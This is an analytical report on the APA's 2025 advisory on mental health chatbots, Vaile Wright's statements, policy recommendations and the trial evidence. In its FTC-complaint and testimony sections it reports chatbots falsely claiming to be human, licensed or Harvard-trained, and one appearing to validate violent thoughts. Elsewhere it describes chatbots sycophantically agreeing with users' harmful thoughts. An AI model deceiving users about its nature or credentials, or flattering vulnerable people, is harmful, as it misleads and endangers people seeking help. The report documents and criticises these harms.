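# The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI chatbots for mental health, and Vaile Wright's part in it

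## How the advisory came about and what Vaile Wright did

The American Psychological Association (APA) published its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* on 13 November 2025. The advisory makes recommendations about consumer software that people use for mental health support, both chatbots such as ChatGPT and wellness apps for managing stress or mood. It is guidance from a professional body, so no company, clinician or lawmaker is legally required to follow it.

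The APA is the largest scientific and professional organization for psychology in the United States, with more than 173,000 members and affiliates, and it had issued health advisories before this one. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Mitchell Prinstein, the APA's chief of psychology, cited a 2023 advisory on social media in adolescence and another on AI and adolescent well-being, which Education Week (2025) dates to June 2025. The November advisory covers users of all ages but is limited to mental health.

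The APA says people turn to this software mostly because care is hard to get. There are too few therapists, many do not accept insurance, and loneliness is growing, while a chatbot is cheap and easy to reach. But the makers of most of these products did not design them to give treatment.

### What the advisory covers

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or audio in response to a prompt. A general-purpose chatbot, which the APA calls a "GenAI chatbot", is a generative AI system that its maker built for broad use and not for mental health care. A purpose-built chatbot is one that its maker developed specifically for mental health support or treatment. A wellness app is a consumer app for stress or well-being whose maker does not claim to treat a disorder, and it may or may not use generative AI. The APA sorts the market into three categories:

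| Category | What belongs in it | Examples | The APA's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | Chatbots whose makers do not claim to address mental health, but which people use for entertainment, companionship or friendship | ChatGPT, Character.AI | Little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release |
| Wellness apps that use generative AI | Chatbots for stress or emotional well-being whose makers make no medical claims | Woebot, Sonia | Some have a basis in evidence-based theories and expert work; others are less transparent |
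| Wellness apps without AI | Apps that promote a healthy lifestyle and general well-being | Mindfulness apps, symptom trackers | No regulation for safety or efficacy, and no cover under health privacy laws |

The table's categories are approximate. It lists Woebot under generative AI, although the APA notes that the app "purports to use rules-based AI", meaning it follows rules its developers set and does not compose new text. Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, is also an awkward fit. The APA defines general-purpose systems as tools for finding information, getting tasks done and generating ideas, which describes ChatGPT much better.

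The APA's advisory excludes tools for clinicians (such as note-taking software and decision support), wearables, ordinary telehealth, and regulated digital therapeutics. A digital therapeutic is software whose maker claims it treats a condition, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. It differs from a wellness app largely in its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. Two apps could hold much the same conversation with a depressed user, and the FDA might review only the one whose maker claims it treats depression.

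The therapeutic alliance is the working bond of trust between patient and therapist, which predicts how well treatment goes. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. The APA accepts some of these products as an adjunct, a tool that a patient uses alongside professional care, not instead of it. It also wants researchers to move beyond the waitlist control, a comparison group whose members receive the treatment only after the trial ends. A trial with a waitlist control can show that an app works better than waiting, but not that it works as well as existing treatments.

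### Who produced it

C. Vaile Wright is a licensed psychologist with a doctorate from the University of Illinois, Urbana-Champaign. She is senior director of the American Psychological Association (APA)'s Office of Health Care Innovation, which works on the safe and effective use of technology in mental health care. The APA describes her as "a prominent spokesperson for APA" in *Unlocking the Power of AI to Transform Mental Health Care*, its announcement of a talk she gave in 2026.

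The APA lists Wright as one of the advisory's three staff leads. The other two are Corbin Evans, deputy chief of advocacy for science and technology, and Ludmila Nunes, senior director for scientific knowledge and expertise. They worked with a panel of 15 experts. Most panelists hold university posts, but a few work in industry, including Alison Cerezo of the company mpathic and Ernest Wayde, founder of Wayde AI. Four other staff members, including Prinstein, served as consultants. The APA does not say who wrote which passage.

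Wright helped lead the work, but she was not its sole author or its only public voice. The press release quotes only the APA's chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr., who is not the Corbin Evans on the list of staff leads. Prinstein took the APA's concerns about chatbots and young people to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

Almost a year before the advisory, the APA had written to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asking it to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists. Arthur Evans signed the letter, and Wright explained it to the press.

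Two lawsuits against Character.AI prompted the APA to act, Harrison Dupré reported in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. In October 2024 a mother sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with a chatbot on the platform, died by suicide. In December 2024 the parents of two teenagers sued in Texas. One of the teenagers, who was angry with his parents for limiting his screen time, had talked with a character that presented itself as a psychologist. A screenshot in the lawsuit shows the character replying, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you", according to a Mashable article reposted by Creative Collaboration as *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025).

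Evans argued that the FTC's duty to stop deceptive practices covers this kind of misrepresentation. He also complained that the chatbots "are not subject to HIPAA compliance", referring to the federal health privacy law, and that nobody requires their makers to show evidence that they work (quoted in Harris, 2025).

Wright told Mashable that several platforms state in their terms of service that they do not provide mental health services, yet host characters that advertise mental health training. "Those two things are at odds," she said, and she did not think consumers should have to work out the difference. The law restricts who can use the title "psychologist," and she wanted the same rule to apply to software. She also asked for robust age verification and said that the APA does not oppose chatbots in general.

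Character.AI answered that every chat carries a disclaimer, and that it had added stronger wording for characters with names such as "psychologist" or "therapist". But when the journalist Harrison Dupré tried one of the platform's popular therapist characters, its replies included claims that it was human, held a license and had a Harvard degree. This was a single test, but it shows the contradiction Wright had described.

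The APA most likely sent the letter in the last three weeks of December 2024. Mashable, which reviewed the letter, and Harris both say it was sent that month, and Evans referred to the Texas lawsuit, which NPR covered on 10 December. A footnote in Wright's congressional testimony gives 15 July 2024, which cannot be right because the letter discusses lawsuits that the families filed in October and December of that year. The July date looks like a slip, and the next footnote similarly dates the APA's advisory on adolescents to May 2024, about a year too early.

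The APA's letter is also easy to confuse with a later complaint by the Consumer Federation of America and a coalition of other groups. *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), dated 10 June 2025, asked state attorneys general, licensing boards and the FTC to investigate the same kind of chatbot. The APA received a copy but was not part of the coalition. It had followed up on its own letter in February 2025, when Arthur Evans told an FTC panel that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025).

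### Wright's statements before the advisory

Wright's run of appearances in 2025 began on 16 July, when she was the guest on the APA podcast Speaking of Psychology for the episode *Can AI help solve the mental health crisis?* (2025). The episode covered whether AI tools could widen access to care and how they might change therapy, a broader subject than the letter to the FTC, which had been about deception.

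Her fullest interview was Scientific American's *Why ChatGPT Shouldn't Be Your Therapist*, which appeared online in August, judging by a reference in Pirate Wires (2025), and in print in November. In it, Wright turned from what chatbots claim to be to how companies design them, and linked sycophancy to a business model that rewards time on the platform. She described a "gray space" in which an app's maker avoids FDA review by saying in the fine print that the app does not provide treatment. She said she would like to see a chatbot based on psychological science, created with help from experts, rigorously tested by researchers and, ideally, regulated by the FDA. Her example was Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers had developed but which was not on the market. On 20 August she also appeared on WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* (2025), a radio program whose guests included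 two other psychologists.

On 3 September Wright testified for the American Psychological Association before the health subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The hearing was about AI in health care generally, and much of her testimony was favorable. She praised "scribes", tools that summarize therapy sessions and draft notes, and called digital therapeutics a responsible path that makers of AI tools might follow. On chatbots, she asked Congress for independent validation of health claims, constant disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and clear accountability when bad advice causes harm. She also told the subcommittee that the APA had urged a second agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, to investigate.

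Wright's main example was a Character.AI chatbot that had presented itself as a psychologist in more than 4.9 million chats. She then cited a lawsuit in which a Character.AI chatbot appeared to validate a user's thoughts of violence against his parents. The executive summary of her testimony combines the two examples and implies that the "psychologist" wrote the violent message. In the full text, Wright attributes the message only to "a Character.ai chatbot", which is the safer version to cite.

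The 4.9 million figure also differs from the 176 million conversations that *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* gives for Character.AI's Psychologist chatbot. The two figures may well belong to different bots, because users create the characters on the platform and a search for a psychologist brings up many. Both figures count conversations, so they don't show how many people took part, believed they were talking to a professional, or came to harm.

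### The FDA talk and its overlap with the advisory

On 6 November, a week before the advisory came out, Wright spoke to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which was meeting to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Her slides, *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (Wright, 2025), contain a three-column table of consumer chatbots that closely resembles the one in the advisory. Two of the columns are nearly the same in both tables and use the same examples, with Woebot and Sonia in one and Character.AI and ChatGPT in the other. The remaining column in the FDA slides describes chatbots that make medical claims and need the agency's clearance, and Wright noted that she knew of none that had it. The advisory excludes regulated products, and the remaining column in its table covers wellness apps without AI.

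The policy requests also overlap. Both texts urge policymakers to address a "critical discrepancy" between the stated intent of these technologies and their actual use, and both suggest a new or inter-agency approach to fill the gaps in FDA oversight. But Wright also made some more technical requests to the FDA committee, including a public list of the products that have FDA clearance and of those under "enforcement discretion", the agency's choice not to enforce its device rules against certain low-risk products. The advisory's recommendations to policymakers do not include that list.

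The overlap does not establish that Wright wrote these parts of the advisory. The work on the advisory must have been nearly complete by 6 November, so she may have been presenting what the panel and staff had already agreed. The advisory also shares language with statements by other APA officials. Prinstein had told the Senate in September that AI should not replace "the essential human relationship that is the bedrock of quality care", words that also appear in the advisory. Wright had said something very similar to the House two weeks before him. APA staff evidently drew on a common stock of phrases, so a shared phrase is weak evidence of who wrote it first.

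### Wright's appearances after publication

Wright kept speaking on the subject in 2026, though the accounts of these events do not show her discussing the advisory by name. On 7 January she gave a keynote at CES, the consumer technology trade show, and on 10 February she was due to take follow-up questions online. The APA advertised the session to developers, investors and policymakers, promising a "roadmap" for building trusted mental health products. The emphasis was on opportunity, as in much of the House testimony.

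On 14 January, a week after the keynote, Wright joined three other experts on a panel that the National Academy of Medicine wrote up in *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*. The write-up doesn't mention the advisory, but Wright's remarks were close to it. She said there is "absolutely no consensus in the field" that chatbots can replace therapy, a blunter version of the APA's wording. She and Laura Erickson-Schroth of The Jed Foundation listed warning signs of excessive use, including changes in sleep, social withdrawal and talking about a chatbot as a friend. The APA gives parents nearly the same list. Wright again said she expected a clinically validated chatbot to arrive and help some people, but stressed that none existed yet.

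The panel was more pessimistic about regulation than the APA had been. In August, Wright had told Scientific American that the APA preferred federal legislation, and the advisory addresses most of its regulatory requests to federal policymakers. The National Academy of Medicine reports that in January the panelists doubted the federal government would ever write rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The academy attributes that doubt to the group and does not name Wright, so it is unclear whether she had changed her mind.

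## What the advisory asks of the public, clinicians, developers and policymakers

The American Psychological Association's central position is that people should not use chatbots or wellness apps to replace a qualified mental health provider. The APA accepts that such a tool "may be appropriate as a supportive adjunct" to an ongoing therapeutic relationship. This applies to every product the advisory covers, including purpose-built chatbots and apps without AI. The APA does not endorse any product as an adjunct.

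The advisory's main reason is that there is no scientific consensus that chatbots have the essential abilities of a trained professional. These include knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding a person's history, reading non-verbal cues and assessing risk. The APA also notes that licensed providers answer to state boards and a code of ethics. A chatbot could therefore become much better at conversation and still fall short, because no licensing board would oversee its advice.

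The advisory has eight recommendations, which in short are:

1. Do not rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy or psychological treatment.
2. Prevent unhealthy relationships with these products and dependence on them.
3. Protect users' privacy and data.
4. Protect users from misrepresentation, misinformation, algorithmic bias and "illusory effectiveness".
5. Create specific safeguards for children, teenagers and vulnerable people.
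6. Teach people how AI and digital products work.
7. Fund rigorous research and give researchers access to data.
8. Do not let the promise of AI distract from fixing the mental health care system.

In its press release, *Artificial intelligence, wellness apps alone cannot solve mental health crisis* (2025), the APA listed as key only the recommendations on treatment, dependence and vulnerable groups. The full advisory addresses several audiences under each heading, so a parent or developer has to look through the whole document to find the recommendations that apply to them.

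### How engagement could lead to harm

Many of the demands rest on an argument that Wright explained to Scientific American. Companies make money by keeping people on the platform, so they build chatbots that hold users' attention. The chatbots do this "by being unconditionally validating and reinforcing, almost to the point of sycophancy". When a vulnerable person expresses a harmful thought, the chatbot agrees, which encourages the person to continue. A therapist may validate a patient too, Wright said, but also has to point out unhealthy patterns and help the patient change them.

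Suppose a man with social anxiety tells a chatbot that he skipped a party because everyone there would have judged him. If the chatbot replies that staying home was the right choice, he will find the next party easier to skip. A therapist could sympathize with his fear and still ask whether he might go for ten minutes next time. In Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, Prinstein later called this "gentle friction".

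The APA adds that people naturally attribute empathy and intent to things that talk like humans. Avatars, warm replies and flattery strengthen this impression. Users who feel they have a relationship with a chatbot may confide more in it and come to depend on it.

The argument is less clear about why chatbots flatter people. Wright blames the business model, while the APA also says that developers train language models to be agreeable. Even a nonprofit with no interest in screen time could release a sycophantic chatbot if its training rewarded agreeable answers. Rules against addictive design would not fix that, so someone would also have to test what the chatbot tells users. The APA asks for both the rules and the testing.

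### Wright's examples of good use

Scientific American asked Wright how an idealized, safe chatbot could help people, and she gave two examples. In one, someone close to a panic attack at two in the morning cannot reach a therapist, so a chatbot reminds them of ways to calm down. In the other, a young person who wants to make friends at school uses a chatbot to practice what to say and then, ideally, says it to real classmates.

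In both examples, Wright was describing what a safe product might do, not endorsing the use of ChatGPT this way today. The APA also warns that relying solely on an app during a mental health emergency can be dangerous, and someone who is panicking may not be able to judge whether they are in one.

In the advisory's version of the social-skills example, a patient with social anxiety might practice introductions with a chatbot alongside therapy, as long as the clinician reminds them that they must eventually practice with people. The APA gives this example only to clinicians, but its advice to the other audiences would also affect the man who skipped the party.

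### The public and parents

People can already act on nearly everything the APA asks of the public. It strongly recommends that users tell their health providers which tools they use, so that providers can spot advice that is unsafe or conflicts with the treatment plan. It also advises users to watch for signs of over-reliance, such as preferring the chatbot to people, hiding their use of it or spending too much time on it. If their use starts to interfere with life, work or safety, the APA advises them to seek professional help.

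The APA also tells people to leave out identifying details, check their privacy settings and ask companies to delete their data. Wright explained in Scientific American that a court could subpoena chat logs and a data breach could expose them. She gave the example of a boss finding out that an employee had discussed their drinking with a chatbot.

For the man with social anxiety, this means telling his therapist that he practices with a chatbot and leaving his name and workplace out of the chats. He should also notice if he starts to look forward to the chatbot more than to meeting people.

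Some of this advice is hard to apply. The APA does not say how much time with a chatbot is too much. It tells people to be "extremely cautious" about sharing sensitive information, but a useful conversation about mental health usually includes sensitive information. Leaving out a name also protects privacy very little if the account is registered under that name.

The APA asks parents to learn about these products, discuss them openly and watch for the changes in sleep and social life that Wright also lists. If a child suddenly starts repeating ideas from a chatbot, parents should ask about the conversations. But the APA acknowledges that for some young people, especially in unsafe homes, a chatbot may be the only private outlet. Close monitoring could take that away, and the advisory does not explain how to balance monitoring with privacy.

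### Clinicians

The APA wants clinicians to ask patients about their use of chatbots and wellness apps without waiting for patients to bring it up. If a patient uses one, the clinician and patient should agree on when and how to use it, and the clinician should regularly review the advice it gives. Clinicians should also explain the risks of bias and data collection.

In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), an NPR story, Wright gave a reason for therapists to ask clients about their chatbot use. An unhappily married client might turn to a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation with their spouse, and a therapist who knows this can help the client have that conversation. In the same story, Tom Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that people tell chatbots things they hide from others for fear of judgment. For some patients, that could include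 suicidal thoughts.

The APA also says that clinicians "must screen for vulnerability-specific risks". A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), for example, may ask again and again whether something terrible will happen. Each reassuring answer brings brief relief, which strengthens the urge to ask again, and a chatbot will keep answering after friends get tired of it. Lilly Payne, who has OCD, told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that texting the Woebot app was easier than asking a friend for reassurance "over and over again". The APA also wants clinicians to look for harmful patterns in patients with psychosis or a history of self-harm, among others, and to look for isolated patients who use a chatbot in place of people.

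Clinicians could start asking patients about chatbot use immediately, but the advisory gives them no script or screening questionnaire. Shaddy Saba and William Weeks, whose paper in JAMA Psychiatry Wright called "very aligned" with the advisory, suggest a neutral opening. According to Michigan Public, the therapist might mention that many people use ChatGPT for emotional support and ask whether the patient has tried it. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) suggests asking how often and when the patient uses a chatbot, what they talk about, how they feel afterward and whether it is replacing something that used to help.

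For the man with social anxiety, the most important question is whether practice with the chatbot is replacing conversations with people. Practicing ten introductions could be progress if he then introduces himself to someone, but practicing fifty without ever doing so would look like avoidance. His therapist could limit the practice and ask each week which people he had spoken to.

The APA admits that many clinicians are "currently ill-equipped" to advise patients on AI products. It asks graduate programs, professional organizations and health systems to train clinicians to do this.

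### Developers

The APA asks developers to make several design changes to reduce dependence:

- tell users clearly and persistently that they are talking to an AI
- prompt users to take breaks
- limit the chatbot's memory
- make the chatbot seem less human
- prevent it from persuading users away from real-life conversations

The advisory also asks developers for safeguards that detect and interrupt harmful conversations, and for tested procedures that connect people in crisis with human help, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The advisory isn't binding, but developers could do all of this without a new law.

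#### Limits on memory

The APA wants developers to limit memory so that users do not feel they are in a continuous relationship. But a chatbot may need memory to detect danger. If a user mentions wanting to die on Monday and asks about medication doses on Thursday, the second question looks harmless without a record of the first conversation. The APA itself says a provider needs to be able to understand a user's history. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) notes that past self-harm and suicide attempts are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to this history.

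Some evidence supports the APA's side. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared language models that used memory systems with models that read the earlier conversations, and found more sycophancy in those with memory systems. The test measured how far users' misconceptions pulled the models away from correct answers, so it did not cover mental health directly. The results also suggest that how a system stores memories matters, not only how much it remembers.

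Giving an assistant memory does not guarantee good support either. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 people. Most of the simulations had a mental health crisis inserted halfway through. After a crisis, an assistant with memory often recommended next steps before the simulated user was ready and often left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up.

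A compromise is to keep only what safety requires. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and does not use them for general personalization. In the company's own tests on deliberately difficult conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the risk was spread across several conversations. The summaries seem compatible with the advisory, which asks developers to limit memory rather than abolish it. But they are also a record of some of a user's most sensitive disclosures. The APA's privacy demands imply that users should be able to delete that record, which would also remove the warning signs.

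#### Reminders, humanlike features and crisis alerts

Constantly reminding people that a chatbot is not human may also do harm. In an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it is not human. Reminders may therefore fail to reduce attachment, and could make an isolated person feel more alone. The two researchers share the APA's concern about emotional dependence on chatbots, and the APA cites an earlier study of theirs as evidence of it. Their objection is weaker when disclosure is meant to prevent deception, since a person who believes a chatbot is human needs to be told otherwise. They want researchers to work out when reminders help and when developers should pause them.

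The demand for fewer humanlike features is a problem for the man practicing introductions, because a useful practice partner has to behave somewhat like a person. But one that responds warmly to everything prepares him badly for strangers who don't. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) names a further risk in its title. A good practice tool might sound natural but sometimes seem bored or change the subject, and then tell him to try the conversation with a colleague.

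Crisis detection can miss emergencies or raise false alarms. Payne told KQED that when she typed the word "suicide" into Woebot, the app treated her as if she were in danger. She did not want to die, but her OCD made her fear that she might someday want to. Woebot's founder replied that the app was not intended for people with OCD or as a crisis service. The APA asks for "rigorously tested" crisis procedures but does not say how many missed emergencies or false alarms would be acceptable. Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that cutting off a conversation with a person in crisis may amount to abandoning them.

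#### Audits before release

The APA wants independent auditors to check products for safety, efficacy, bias and data security before release, and human reviewers to keep checking samples of conversations afterward. The audits would cover "all AI models intended for wellness or mental health support". Read literally, that phrase excludes ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build for that purpose. The gap is odd because one of the APA's main complaints is that people use products for mental health whatever their makers intended.

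### Policymakers

Lawmakers could turn some of the requests to developers into legal duties. The table compares what the APA asks of the two groups.

| Subject | What the APA asks of developers | What it asks policymakers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a professional | Prevent AI from claiming to be licensed or inventing credentials | Make it illegal |
| Dependence | Add break prompts, limit memory, reduce humanlike features | Limit features that deceive users or foster high emotional dependence |
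| Testing | Get independent audits of wellness and mental health models | Set standards for each product category; require independent testing of systems that children can use |
| Crisis response | Build and test ways to connect users with human help | No specific request |
| Privacy | Explain what they collect and how users can delete it | Require protective default settings; ban the sale of health and personal data from AI conversations |
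| Research | Give independent researchers access to relevant data | Require access and fund independent studies |

Most of the requests to policymakers would require new laws or regulations, so an individual can only campaign for them. The proposed ban on impersonation may be a partial exception, because the APA had argued to the FTC that existing rules against deception already cover impersonation.

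The APA wants the standards for each category to apply "regardless of intent", and suggests a new or inter-agency approach to products that the FDA does not review. A company could sell the man with social anxiety a "conversation practice" app without making any medical claim, and so avoid FDA review, even though he uses it to manage a disorder. Under the APA's proposal, the app would still have to meet a standard. The APA does not say what the standards should contain or which agency should enforce them.

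The advisory also asks for a right to "mental privacy", which would protect data that AI can use to infer a mental state the person has not knowingly revealed. The phrase is vague, but Wright's House testimony for the American Psychological Association gives examples of such data, including eye movements and brain activity recorded by wearables. Oddly, the advisory puts wearables outside its scope. The right could still matter for the products the advisory covers, since a chatbot might infer depression from someone's writing, but the APA does not say this explicitly.

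Wright went further than the advisory on some points. She told Scientific American that federal law could restrict advertising, reduce "addictive coding tactics" and stop companies from calling a chatbot a psychologist or a therapist. The advisory recommends banning chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but notes that "therapist" is an unregulated term in most states. A company might therefore comply with that ban and still offer an "AI therapist", which the law Wright described would prevent.

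She also suggested that companies could be required to report how often they detect suicidal ideation, along with any suicide attempts and deaths they know of. The advisory does not include this proposal. The public would see figures that only the companies now hold, but the figures would be hard to compare. A company with better detection would report more cases and could look more dangerous than a competitor that missed them. Companies would also rarely learn what happened to a user after a conversation ended. The reports would be more useful if independent researchers could check how each company detects and counts cases.

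### People without a therapist

A tool can be an adjunct to professional care only if the user has that care. The APA acknowledges that many people turn to chatbots because they cannot find or afford a therapist. These people have no clinician who will ask about their use, set limits with them or screen them for risks. The APA says that people in low-income and rural communities may face a higher risk of dependence for this reason. In a 2026 press release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, it added that many more people may be using chatbots without professional guidance.

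Wright was somewhat more open to such use when she testified to the House for the American Psychological Association. She said therapeutic chatbots and digital therapeutics can offer help to people "who might otherwise receive none", although they work best and most safely alongside a professional. The advisory mainly calls for better access to care. It asks policymakers to train and retain more professionals and broaden insurance coverage, and describes putting unregulated chatbots ahead of such investment as "an abdication of our responsibility". That is a reasonable goal for a health system, but it will not help someone who needs support this week. The advisory warns that person about dependence and privacy, but says little about which uses would be reasonable.

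The APA asks researchers to find out whether AI tools can safely support patients on long waiting lists. It also wants randomized trials with long-term follow-up that include vulnerable groups, and studies of when attachment to a chatbot becomes unhealthy. The APA wants trials to move beyond waitlist controls, but for someone who would otherwise get no care, waiting is still the relevant comparison, provided the trial also measures harm.

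## The evidence behind the warning

The American Psychological Association's advisory cites 78 references, some of which support the claims they are cited for much better than others. Together they are good evidence that nobody has shown chatbots can safely replace therapists, but much weaker evidence of how often chatbots harm people.

### How many people use chatbots for mental health

The APA calls emotional support one of the most common uses of generative AI chatbots in 2025. One of its three sources is a Harvard Business Review ranking that put therapy and companionship first. Marc Zao-Sanders, who compiled the ranking, explained his method in *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025). He read posts on Reddit and Quora, along with some articles, and tallied the relevant posts. The final ranking is based on perceived usefulness and scale of impact.

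That method cannot measure how common a use is. Someone who talked to ChatGPT through a bereavement may be more likely to post about it than someone who asked it to fix a spreadsheet. The next edition, *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), ranked therapy and companionship first again, but that doesn't remove this problem. The APA's other two sources don't help much either, since one is Luo and colleagues' analysis of social media posts and the other is a survey limited to people with mental health conditions.

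Chat logs are better evidence of what people do. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, noted that a study by OpenAI with researchers at Duke and Harvard gave quite a different picture of ChatGPT use from the ranking. But even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic could involve many people. United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, put weekly users at more than 700 million in July 2025. If only one in a hundred of the 2.5 billion daily messages were about the user's feelings, that would still be 25 million a day. The APA's statement that millions of people use these tools for unmet mental health needs is therefore much safer than its claim about the most common uses.

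Surveys can count people instead of messages, but the results depend on who the researchers ask. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reported on adolescents and young adults, while *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* covers US adults of all ages. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, described a study of adults who already use generative AI. The APA cites the survey with the narrowest group, which Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*.

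| Source | Whom the percentage describes | Share using AI for mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University School of Public Health | US adolescents and young adults | More than 1 in 10; about 1 in 5 at ages 18–21 |
| *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* | US adults in the survey | 24% |
| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | Nearly a third; almost half of those in severe distress |
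| Rousmaniere and colleagues | US adults with a mental health condition who already use language models | 48.7% |

The 24% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. After adjusting it, the researchers estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults use language models for mental health, whereas 24% of all US adults would be more than 60 million.

The APA also says that 33% of teens would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person. It cites a 2025 report by Robb and Mann for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use. The figure's meaning depends heavily on whether it covers all teens or only those who use AI companions, and on whether the question was about a general preference or something a teen had done once. Wright's FDA slides give other Common Sense Media figures on why teens use companions. The most common reason was entertainment,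 at 30%. Only 12% chose being able to share things they would not tell friends or family, and 9% found a companion easier than talking to real people. The questions differ, so these answers do not contradict the 33%, but they make it hard to believe that a third of all teenagers prefer AI for serious conversations. In a survey of adults by Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University, most respondents preferred human professionals to AI, although heavy AI users rated the two about equally.

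### Whether chatbots help

The strongest single trial the APA cites for a benefit is Heinz, Mackin and colleagues' 2025 study of Therabot, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waitlist, and measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

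Average depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waitlist group, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. For anxiety and weight concerns, the appraisal gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For anxiety, *d* was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight weeks, and for weight concerns it fell from 0.82 to 0.63 over the same period.

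These are impressive results, but the people on the waitlist improved too. A drop of five points on the PHQ-9 is usually considered meaningful for a patient, and the Therabot group improved by more than that. But only the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points, can be attributed to Therabot. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot, which may have affected how they rated their own symptoms. About 27% were receiving other treatment.

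Trained staff checked Therabot's messages after it sent them and contacted participants when something was wrong. The Mental Elf reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. The trial is therefore good evidence for a purpose-built chatbot under close supervision, whereas nobody checks the replies when a person uses ChatGPT at home.

Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist, which complicates the APA's warning about a "false sense of therapeutic alliance". The APA could reply that the feeling is real but the relationship is one-sided. Even so, the bond would be useful if it helps people improve.

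#### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

The APA says that the studies showing benefits do not cover general-purpose chatbots. Kuta, Novak and colleagues have since tested one in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026). They asked 60 people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Another 44 used ChatMind, an app built around solution-focused therapy, and 43 had no intervention. None of the 147 was in psychiatric treatment.

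Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group without a chatbot, with effect sizes (*d*) of 0.44 for ChatGPT and 0.47 for ChatMind. Kuta and colleagues found no significant improvement in anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, though a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.

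The ChatGPT result is encouraging but may not hold up. The researchers had not planned that comparison as a main test and did not correct it for the number of outcomes they examined. The simplest correction for four outcomes would raise its *p*-value from .02 to .08, above the usual cutoff of .05. The study also had no group that spent the same time writing in a diary or talking to a friend, so ChatGPT itself may not have been what helped.

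An even smaller pilot, *GenAI-DBT* (2026), compared a general-purpose chatbot, a static website and a purpose-built AI tool for practicing mindfulness. The 45 students kept to the program in 71% of weeks with the purpose-built tool, 53% with the website and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. The formats differed less in broader self-reported outcomes. A purpose-built tool may keep people practicing, but the pilot was too small to show whether that improves their health.

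Longer follow-up has been less encouraging. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that a chatbot offered to new and expectant mothers did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, apparently describes the same study.

#### What the trials show together

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of ten trials with 1,301 participants, found a moderate reduction in depression (*d* = 0.40). In the eight trials that measured anxiety, the effect was close to zero.

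*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a larger, more recent and less favorable review of 20 randomized trials of generative AI. The pooled effect on depression was 0.21, which would be a little over one point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as in the Therabot trial. A stricter statistical method widened the range of plausible effects to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 trials at high risk of bias and two at low risk. Few trials followed people beyond three months, and most reported little about safety.

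The Therabot trial looks like an unusually good result, and a reader who knows only that trial will expect too much. The APA calls the research preliminary and notes the lack of large, high-quality trials. Research from 2026 mostly supports that judgment.

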